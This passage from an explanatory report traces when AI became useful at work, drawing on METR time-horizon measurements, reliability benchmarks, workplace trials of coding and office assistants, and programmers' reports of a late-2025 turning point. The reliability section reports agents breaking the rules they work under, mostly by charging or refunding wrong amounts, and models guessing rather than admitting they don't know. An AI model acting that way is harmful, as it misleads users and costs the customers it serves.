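| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon in the table is more than an hour longer than METR's original figure because METR later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised some of the old ones. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Only the figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, so the last increase in the table was probably somewhat bigger than it looks.

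The best estimates point to February 2026 as the date when AI could first do a full working day's software task half the time. But GPT-5's interval extends to eight hours, which would allow August 2025, and Opus 4.6's interval starts well below eight hours, which would allow a date after February 2026. The series shows nothing unusual in November 2025, when some practitioners reported a sudden jump in what the tools could do. Opus 4.5 was about where the existing trend would have put it.

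A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems that Opus 4.5 solved at most half the time and Opus 4.6 nearly always solved.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very easy tasks, which made its curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

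In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked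 them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, so such an error would shift any date read off the chart by about five months.

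Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and progress since then has been more impressive than the time-horizon chart suggests.

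### Why one curve is steep and the other flat

Mertens and colleagues compared how quickly AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer in their own data and in METR's. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of a given length, the slope from their data implies that it will succeed about 53% of the time on tasks ten times as long, while the slope they obtain from METR's data implies about 34%.

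They considered several explanations for why the MIT curve is flatter than METR's. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, which models nearly always get right, but leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed the slope. Errors in the raters' estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Pooling many models into one curve didn't explain it either, because nearly all the curves for individual models were as flat.

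METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with a definite answer, and many consist of a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 10 steps 90% of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 37% of the time. By contrast, a manager may well accept a report or lesson plan with one weak paragraph.

The format of the MIT tasks probably matters as much as the kind of work. The curve for computing and mathematical tasks in the MIT data is nearly as flat as the rest, so the contrast can't simply be between programming and office work. Each scenario was about 150 words long, and the researchers told the models to answer in no more than 700. Much of a 20-hour job consists of finding things out, asking people and revising. If a scenario supplies all the facts and asks for a page of text, the remaining work may not be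 much harder than a one-hour job. The curve would probably be steeper if the models had to do the whole job.

Even METR's steeper curve doesn't give precise dates. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, a gap of nearly two and a half doublings. At METR's doubling times since 2023, models would take about a year to go from completing a software task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, the same improvement on a text task would take nearly four years.

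### Reliability

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent that got a task right on Monday will get it right again on Tuesday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure this separately. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
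- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and broken tools.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it will fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks the rules it works under, and how much harm results.

One measure of an agent's consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated attempts. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four scores 1, while an agent that succeeds three times in five on every task scores 0.04. A firm could safely give the first agent its six tasks and do the other four by hand, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

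Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made the tools fail a fifth of the time. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, despite large gains in accuracy. It improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

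Agents generally handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when someone reworded a request, a weakness OpenAI acknowledged when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Newer models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and they broke fewer rules. In customer service, their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and the overall score depends on choices that not every user would make. For example, part of the score measures whether an agent takes similar steps in a similar order each time, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only wants a usable letter. Outcome consistency would matter to both, and it was also low for every model.

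The customer service test originally had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 because other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Models scored much higher on the corrected set, so anyone who used the original test to date their capability would have chosen too late a date.

People can still use a tool with low reliability if someone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues give this as the reason coding assistants spread so widely. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable working alone. A model can therefore be ready for supervised use long before unsupervised use.

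How a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer matters too. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge in economically relevant fields. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

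A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers, because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest. The first gives a wrong answer to about 12% of all questions and the second to about 6%. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, because nobody has to catch an error when a model says it doesn't know.

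The newest of the four models guessed the most, so this kind of reliability doesn't always improve with each release. Firms that bought the leading models from different sellers in the same month could have had very different experiences.

### Clean instructions and missing context

The tests all greatly simplify professional work by giving the model everything it needs. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each GDPval task in the prompt and left out work that depends on tacit knowledge, specialised company software, personal data or talking to other people. The MIT scenarios were also self-contained by design. In a real office, someone has to work out what the task is and find the relevant files, and the person who could explain a discrepancy in those files has often left.

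METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, so the horizons overstate how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the gap can be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons, which he inferred from models' scores on a broader index, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may be error in his inference, since METR didn't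 measure those horizons itself. But even if the error made the ratios ten times too large, the inferred horizons would still be three to four times as long.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of the newest models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two that led its own index of AI capabilities.

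Missing context makes the dates drawn from these tests too early, but other simplifications make them too late. In GDPval, a model gets one attempt at the whole job, whereas a worker using a chatbot can read the first draft, point out what is wrong and ask for another. Most tests also give no credit for partial help. In the MIT data, a score of 4 to 6 meant that an answer was useful after some editing, and about nine in ten answers scored 4 or higher, even though many of the models dated from 2023 and 2024. For most of these tasks, AI probably became able to produce a draft worth editing in 2023 or 2024, given a clear request and all the facts. Summer 2025, when the best models passed 70% on the hour-and-a-half tasks, is the date for work that needs no editing.

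Researchers can't always test older models later. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had already tested, partly because sellers had withdrawn some of the others. Retesting GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It is therefore especially hard to test what models could do in December 2022, when the accountant sent her first reminder letter.

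## Workplace experiments and practitioners' reports of a turning point

Trials from 2023 are a better record of how useful the early models were at work, because nobody has to bring those models back to test them. In most of these trials, researchers randomly chose which workers got the tool, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the tool rather than from keener workers choosing it.

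### The first trials

The earliest evidence predates ChatGPT. In late 2020 a company that sells business software began giving its customer-support staff an assistant that followed their chats and suggested replies. It was built on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that year. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tracked 5,172 support workers as the tool spread through the company. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour. The company introduced it team by team rather than at random, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with a similar assistant at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, also found signs that the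 assistant disrupted how top performers worked.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested ChatGPT itself in early 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders from the same occupations rated their work 18% higher. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular company or client, so they resemble the accountant's reminder letters much more than her tax letters. For such writing, ChatGPT was useful within a few months of its release.

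In a 2023 trial, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and found both a success and a failure. The success was on 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of these tasks, worked about 25% faster, and got quality ratings over 40% higher than those without it.

For the other exercise, the researchers deliberately chose a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. The spreadsheets pointed to one answer, but a careful reading of the interview notes pointed to another. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had GPT-4. Many of those with GPT-4 evidently didn't notice that they needed to overrule it. Both exercises were ordinary consulting work to them, so a consultancy that had timed only the first would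 have dated GPT-4's usefulness to spring 2023, which would have been wrong for some of its work.

The early programming trials used GitHub Copilot, which couldn't yet carry out a task by itself. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues found a 55.8% gain when developers built a simple web server in JavaScript. This was an easy test for Copilot because code for basic web servers is common online, so the model's training data probably included many versions of it.

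Cui and colleagues ran trials with 4,867 developers doing their regular work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who had GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Microsoft's developers submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week with Copilot, compared with 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

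Counting tasks can exaggerate a gain, because a tool may lead people to split the same work into more pieces. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain Cui and colleagues found was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well got little or nothing. So even for one product, when it became useful depends on the programmer.

### Copilot in 66 firms

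These early trials mostly measured one kind of task at a time. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues studied general office work instead. Their six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 models, covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms and assigned licences by lottery.

In the second half of the trial, the 80% or so who used the tool spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. At the accounting firm's rate of $60 an hour, two hours a week is worth about $520 a month, and a licence cost $30. By that measure, the tool was useful by 2024 even if most of the estimated saving was an error.

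But Dillon and colleagues didn't detect any change in how much work people did or what kind. Workers may have spent the saved time on things the software doesn't record, or gone home earlier. An employer looking at output would have seen no change, which could help explain why some managers thought in 2024 that the tools made no difference while their staff didn't want to give them up. The date when the tools became useful therefore depends on whether the time saved counts by itself or only once the firm gets something out of it.

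### Slower with AI

The best-known negative result comes from programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects on behalf of METR. Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI on each one.

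The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Outside the trial, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

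Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it. A developer who could tell when AI would help would have used it only then, and would be unlikely to end up slower on average. But in the screen recordings that METR analysed, developers used AI on 83.6% of the tasks that permitted it. Their misplaced confidence in AI was therefore probably one cause of the slowdown. Their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly accurate, and they misjudged only how AI would affect the time.

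In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

The developers also slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code. The break-even formula shows why familiarity might have this effect. Suppose prompting and checking take 20 minutes and the developer catches every failure. The AI is worth using if it succeeds a third of the time for a newcomer who needs an hour to do the task by hand, but it must succeed 80% of the time for a developer who needs 25 minutes.

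Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. A more serious limitation is that the study had only 16 developers, all working on mature projects with strict reviewers. Becker and colleagues caution that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been very small.

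Still, the tools of spring 2025 were apparently not yet useful to these people for this work, about two years after the junior developers in Cui and colleagues' study had begun to benefit from a much weaker tool.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and warned readers not to rely on them.

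| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates for the returning developers changed from a slowdown with AI to a speedup within about half a year. But both later intervals include the possibility of no effect, and the returning developers' interval overlaps with the one from the first trial.

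The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Taking part meant doing about half of their tasks without it, and a growing number refused. One developer from the first trial said they were torn between helping the research and liking AI too much to do without it. Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must account for some of the refusals. Even so, the terms were fairly generous. For example, a developer with ten tasks that each take two hours by hand and one hour with AI would work five extra hours by giving up AI on half of them. The trial would pay $750 for all 15 hours, or $150 for each extra hour. Someone who turns that down must value their time very highly, expect AI to save much more than half the time, or dislike working by hand.

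In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

Even one such omission can greatly change the estimated saving. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and withholds an eleventh that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. METR's first trial estimated the average proportional change in time per task. Calculated that way, the saving is 4% on the ten submitted tasks and about 22% on all eleven. If the ten tasks take two hours each by hand, the saving in total hours across all eleven is 47%, because the withheld task is as long as the other ten combined.

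METR lists other difficulties:

- Some developers failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the remaining ones make working by hand look faster than it is.
- Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken them.
- Some said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, so a difference in time wasn't the whole difference.
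- Some chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, including tasks that suited the agents' strengths.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, because the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected the most from AI, and no comparable group with low expectations was missing. But this inference assumes that people's expectations were roughly right, and the first trial had found them badly wrong. If developers who refuse to work without AI are merely the most overconfident, leaving them out wouldn't bias the estimate much.

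METR is more confident about the direction of the change than its size. Its February update calls the data only very weak evidence for how much faster developers had become, but its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial wrote that models had become strikingly more capable since February 2025, and that later ones, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, needed far less guidance.

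AI therefore most likely became useful to experienced developers working on their own projects sometime between summer 2025 and early 2026. METR pooled the tasks from the second trial, so its estimates can't narrow the date to a month.

### Trials of agents

Trials take a long time to publish, so some that appeared in 2026 tested much older agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on its shopping site Taobao. It covered 680,676 chats and 647 customer-service workers, all of them remote gig workers paid by the chat. For 302 of them, an AI agent handled certain standard requests from start to finish. The worker supervised these chats, stepped in when necessary and dealt with all other chats as before. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

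The agent made chats shorter. Customers were about as likely to come back within a week about the same problem, but they gave substantially lower ratings to the kind of chats that the agent handled. The workers' other chats benefited because the workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality didn't change materially.

The outcome of a failure depended on when a person stepped in. Alibaba's software alerted the worker supervising the agent when the agent was stuck, and also when the customer was getting annoyed. Workers could usually rescue the chat in the first case. In the second, the customer was often already angry, and workers put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. In the break-even formula, this is a failure that the checker noticed too late to avoid most of the loss.

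The agent succeeded in a narrow role a year before ChatGPT agent came out. Fewer than 10% of Taobao's chats were of the standard kind that Alibaba considered suitable for it, and even those needed a person on hand. Alibaba still extended the agent to all its workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended. It can hardly have had time to analyse the ratings first, so its adoption date is a poor guide to whether it had good evidence that the agent was useful.

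Agents can also speed up one task but hurt work on the next. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a larger board. A random half had an agent that edited the code for them. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

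The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When the researchers asked everyone to add features without the agent, its users had little advantage left, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. They still preferred it because it was quick and easy, though they admitted that they understood less.

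If the trial had stopped after the first task, the agent would have appeared well ahead. The later tasks matter more to a firm that has to maintain its software for years, though it could presumably use an agent for those too. The participants were also students working for course credit, and professional developers may take more care to understand code they will be responsible for.

Balepur and colleagues gave the comparison group a restricted chatbot partly because participants in studies often use ChatGPT even when told not to. METR has also moved towards giving comparison groups AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, every participant had AI and was randomly assigned a model. Each spent eight hours of active working time speeding up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to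 match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This design avoids the refusals and the withheld tasks because nobody has to give up AI or choose their own work. It measures how much one model improves on another, but not how either compares with working by hand. It was also a pilot on a single task, in which the success of each change could be judged by timing. By late 2026, it may no longer be practical to compare many developers' work with and without AI.

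### The November 2025 reports

Many programmers date the change more precisely than the trials can. Simon Willison, who had written about language models almost daily for years, wrote on 4 January 2026 that two new models had taken coding agents across "an invisible capability line", letting them solve many harder problems. Willison later quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote in February that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Martin Fowler, a software engineer known for his books on program design, dated the change to November 2025 in *November Inflection* (2026), mainly because of Claude Opus 4.5.

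Willison has collected similar reports on his blog. Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software firm, said in *The New York Times* that the tools had been "halting and clumsy" until November. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic of coding agents, called Claude Opus 4.5 an order of magnitude better than models released only months earlier.

| Who | When they wrote | Date of the change | Models or tools named |
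|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | January 2026 | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Willison, on his collection page | Undated | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Ford | February 2026 | November 2025 | Claude Code |
| Karpathy | February 2026 | December 2025 | None |
| Woolf | February 2026 | Release of Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 and later models |
| Fowler | May 2026 | November 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, also GPT-5.2 |

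Willison and Fowler both place GPT-5.2 in November, but OpenAI released it on 11 December. This may be why Willison's collection page names GPT-5.1 instead, and the December release would also fit Karpathy's choice of that month. The disagreement over the month is minor, since other dates for AI's arrival at work differ by years. Most of these practitioners name Opus 4.5.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reports were fully independent. Fowler quotes Willison, and Willison chose the posts for his collection under a label containing the words "november-2025-inflection". People who noticed no change that month also had no reason to write about it. Still, Ford and Woolf describe their own projects, and it would be odd for so many experienced programmers to settle on the same few weeks if nothing had happened.

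Programmers didn't all notice the change at once. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Willison wrote about how difficult it had become to evaluate new models. He called the model an inflection point about six weeks later. Fowler suggests that the Christmas break helped, because people who had been too busy to experiment had a couple of weeks to try the new models. If so, the change seemed sudden partly because programmers were paying more attention. Someone who had last tried an agent in the spring and tried again at Christmas would have seen eight months of progress at once.

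METR's time horizons show no jump in November. Opus 4.5's was only about one and a half times GPT-5's. But steady progress can still change what people do quite suddenly. On METR's curve, with the slope implied by its first results for GPT-5, these horizons mean that the success rate on a two-hour task rose from about 61% to 69%. If a programmer breaks even on such a task when the agent succeeds 65% of the time, the agent went from wasting time to saving it between August and November. A programmer whose tasks mostly have similar break-even rates would notice a sudden change, and Willison similarly describes incremental improvement that crosses a line.

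The most serious reason to doubt reports that agents became useful in November is METR's first trial, in which experienced developers were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all. Those reports rely on the same kind of judgement, as does METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

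The gap between speed and value matters for reports like Ford's. He used Claude Code to finish side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or more, and he estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for a data conversion that he now did for a friend. The work may well have cost that much in 2021, but a project that someone leaves untouched for ten years probably isn't worth much to them. METR suspects that AI users are spending more time on such tasks because they now take less effort. Seven people in its survey claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

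What people did is better evidence than their estimates, though it can also mislead. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, had been programming for almost four decades when he wrote his last lines of code by hand sometime in late 2025. He has since released plenty of software written by agents under his direction. People are less likely to be mistaken about such a change than about a percentage. METR's developers were also giving up money to keep using AI. But many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down, and some said that AI made the work less effort. METR was also recruiting for its second trial from August, so some of the reluctance to work without AI probably began before Opus 4.5 came out.

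Many of the striking examples come from work that is easy to check or that nobody else has to accept. Willison used OpenAI's coding agent and GPT-5.2 to translate a web page parsing library from Python into JavaScript in four and a half hours. The original library's author had also built it with agents, using a comprehensive set of existing tests. But in March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of established projects would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed automated tests. This is consistent with the November reports but limits them, because an agent can become good enough for a programmer's own projects before it is good enough for a large shared one.

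November or December 2025 is a reasonable date for coding agents becoming useful to many skilled programmers, as long as it refers to a few months and not to a particular release. It doesn't carry over to other office work. Programmers have automated tests, can undo an agent's changes with one command, and were already used to reviewing each other's code, but a better coding agent doesn't make a tax letter quicker to check. The trial closest to the accounting firm's work, which tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, found time savings on email with models from 2023 and 2024, well before programmers noticed their turning point.

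## From buying the tool to routine use inside firms

The accounting firm bought its seats in June 2024, but most of its staff did not draft letters with the tool every week until autumn 2025. In between, the models improved and the firm learned how to use them. If the delay was due to the models, autumn 2025 is a fair date for when AI became good enough for the firm's letters. But if the firm mainly needed time to learn, the tool may have been good enough a year earlier, and a date based on use would be too late.

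### What has to happen after the purchase

A firm has to read the seller's terms on data storage and decide what client information staff may type into the tool. Many employers at first restricted ChatGPT because they worried about confidentiality and wrong answers. In Denmark that phase had mostly passed by late 2024, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which reports a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 occupations chosen because chatbots could plausibly save time in them, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. Workers reported that about 43% of employers encouraged chatbots, 21% allowed them and 6% banned them. Some bans persisted in fields such as financial advice and law, where data are sensitive or accuracy is especially important.

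Legal clearance delays the use that employers know about more than it delays use overall. Among workers whose employers had not encouraged chatbots, bought them or offered training, about 41% had still used one at work, and 7% used one every day.

A firm can let staff use a chatbot without giving the chatbot access to the firm's documents. The accounting firm's tool can write a reminder letter from one line of instructions, but for a tax letter it needs the client's file. Staff can paste in the relevant pages each time, which makes prompting more work. Or the firm can connect the tool to its document store, but the firm must then decide which clients' files each employee may see through the tool.

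*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Etheridge and Morais, analyses a survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms from early 2026. Over half used AI, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and about one in ten had a system built around its own operations. Roughly a fifth of the firms with tailored systems had cut staff because of AI, compared with 3% of those using only general tools. So the lack of a connection to a firm's own systems probably limits changes to how the firm works more than it limits everyday drafting, although firms that already planned to cut staff may also be more likely to pay for a tailored system.

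Staff also have to learn what the tool is good for. In the Danish survey, 57% of workers had used a chatbot at work where the employer had only bought an enterprise version, 69% where it had only offered training and 76% where it had only encouraged use. Where employers had done all three, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Buying the product made the least difference, so the purchase date is a poor guide to when staff started using it.

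Workers who received training without encouragement reported smaller gains than workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that such courses mainly aimed to prevent misuse. They compared similar workers in the same occupation, but some employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already keen. Firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so two almost identical accounting firms could have reached routine use at quite different times.

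Then the firm needs rules about who checks the output, which many firms lack. The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April 2026, and 50 longer follow-up interviews. Saxton (2026) notes in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* that most of the firms in the longer interviews had no documented policy on AI. In the telephone survey, 81% of firms using AI checked its output, down from 84% a year earlier, and 8% of medium-sized firms did no checking.

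The drop from 84% to 81% may have come from new users rather than from earlier users checking less. The share of firms using AI doubled over the year, so about half of the 2026 users were probably new. If the earlier users still checked at the old rate, a 78% rate among the new ones would explain the whole drop.

A firm can reach routine use sooner by not deciding who checks the tool's output. But it then has little idea what share of failures its staff catch, a number it needs for the break-even formula. Until it has rules for checking, a prudent firm should not let the tool act unsupervised or handle work in which a mistake is expensive.

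Checking also creates work for people who never use the tool. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved reviewing AI output or making sure that AI use complied with rules and ethical standards, and another 26% involved building chatbots into the firm's work. One in ten of the teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots, largely from dealing with their students' use of them.

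In the same government survey, 67% of British adopters and 78% of firms planning to adopt AI said they were held back by limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for them (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Among non-adopters, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return. The lack of a business case delays the decision to buy, and a lack of skills delays use after that decision.

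### Reviewers with twice the work

Even when staff use the tool all day, the firm may have to reorganise work around it before benefiting much. The best evidence of this comes from software development, where every change is recorded.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, including 196,212 pull requests and logs of who used which AI tool. Conditions for AI at the company were unusually favourable, because it set no limit on spending on the tools and much of its code was new.

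The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew further as they used it more. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

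He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers whose use of AI didn't change in the same month. By this comparison, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both users and non-users of the logged tools. It may also have come from AI, for example through automated reviewers that checked everyone's work, so the true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.09 times.

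The average effect of adoption might also be lower. Two methods that compare users only with people who hadn't yet started put it at 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use AI more, so this doesn't prove that heavier use would triple other developers' output.

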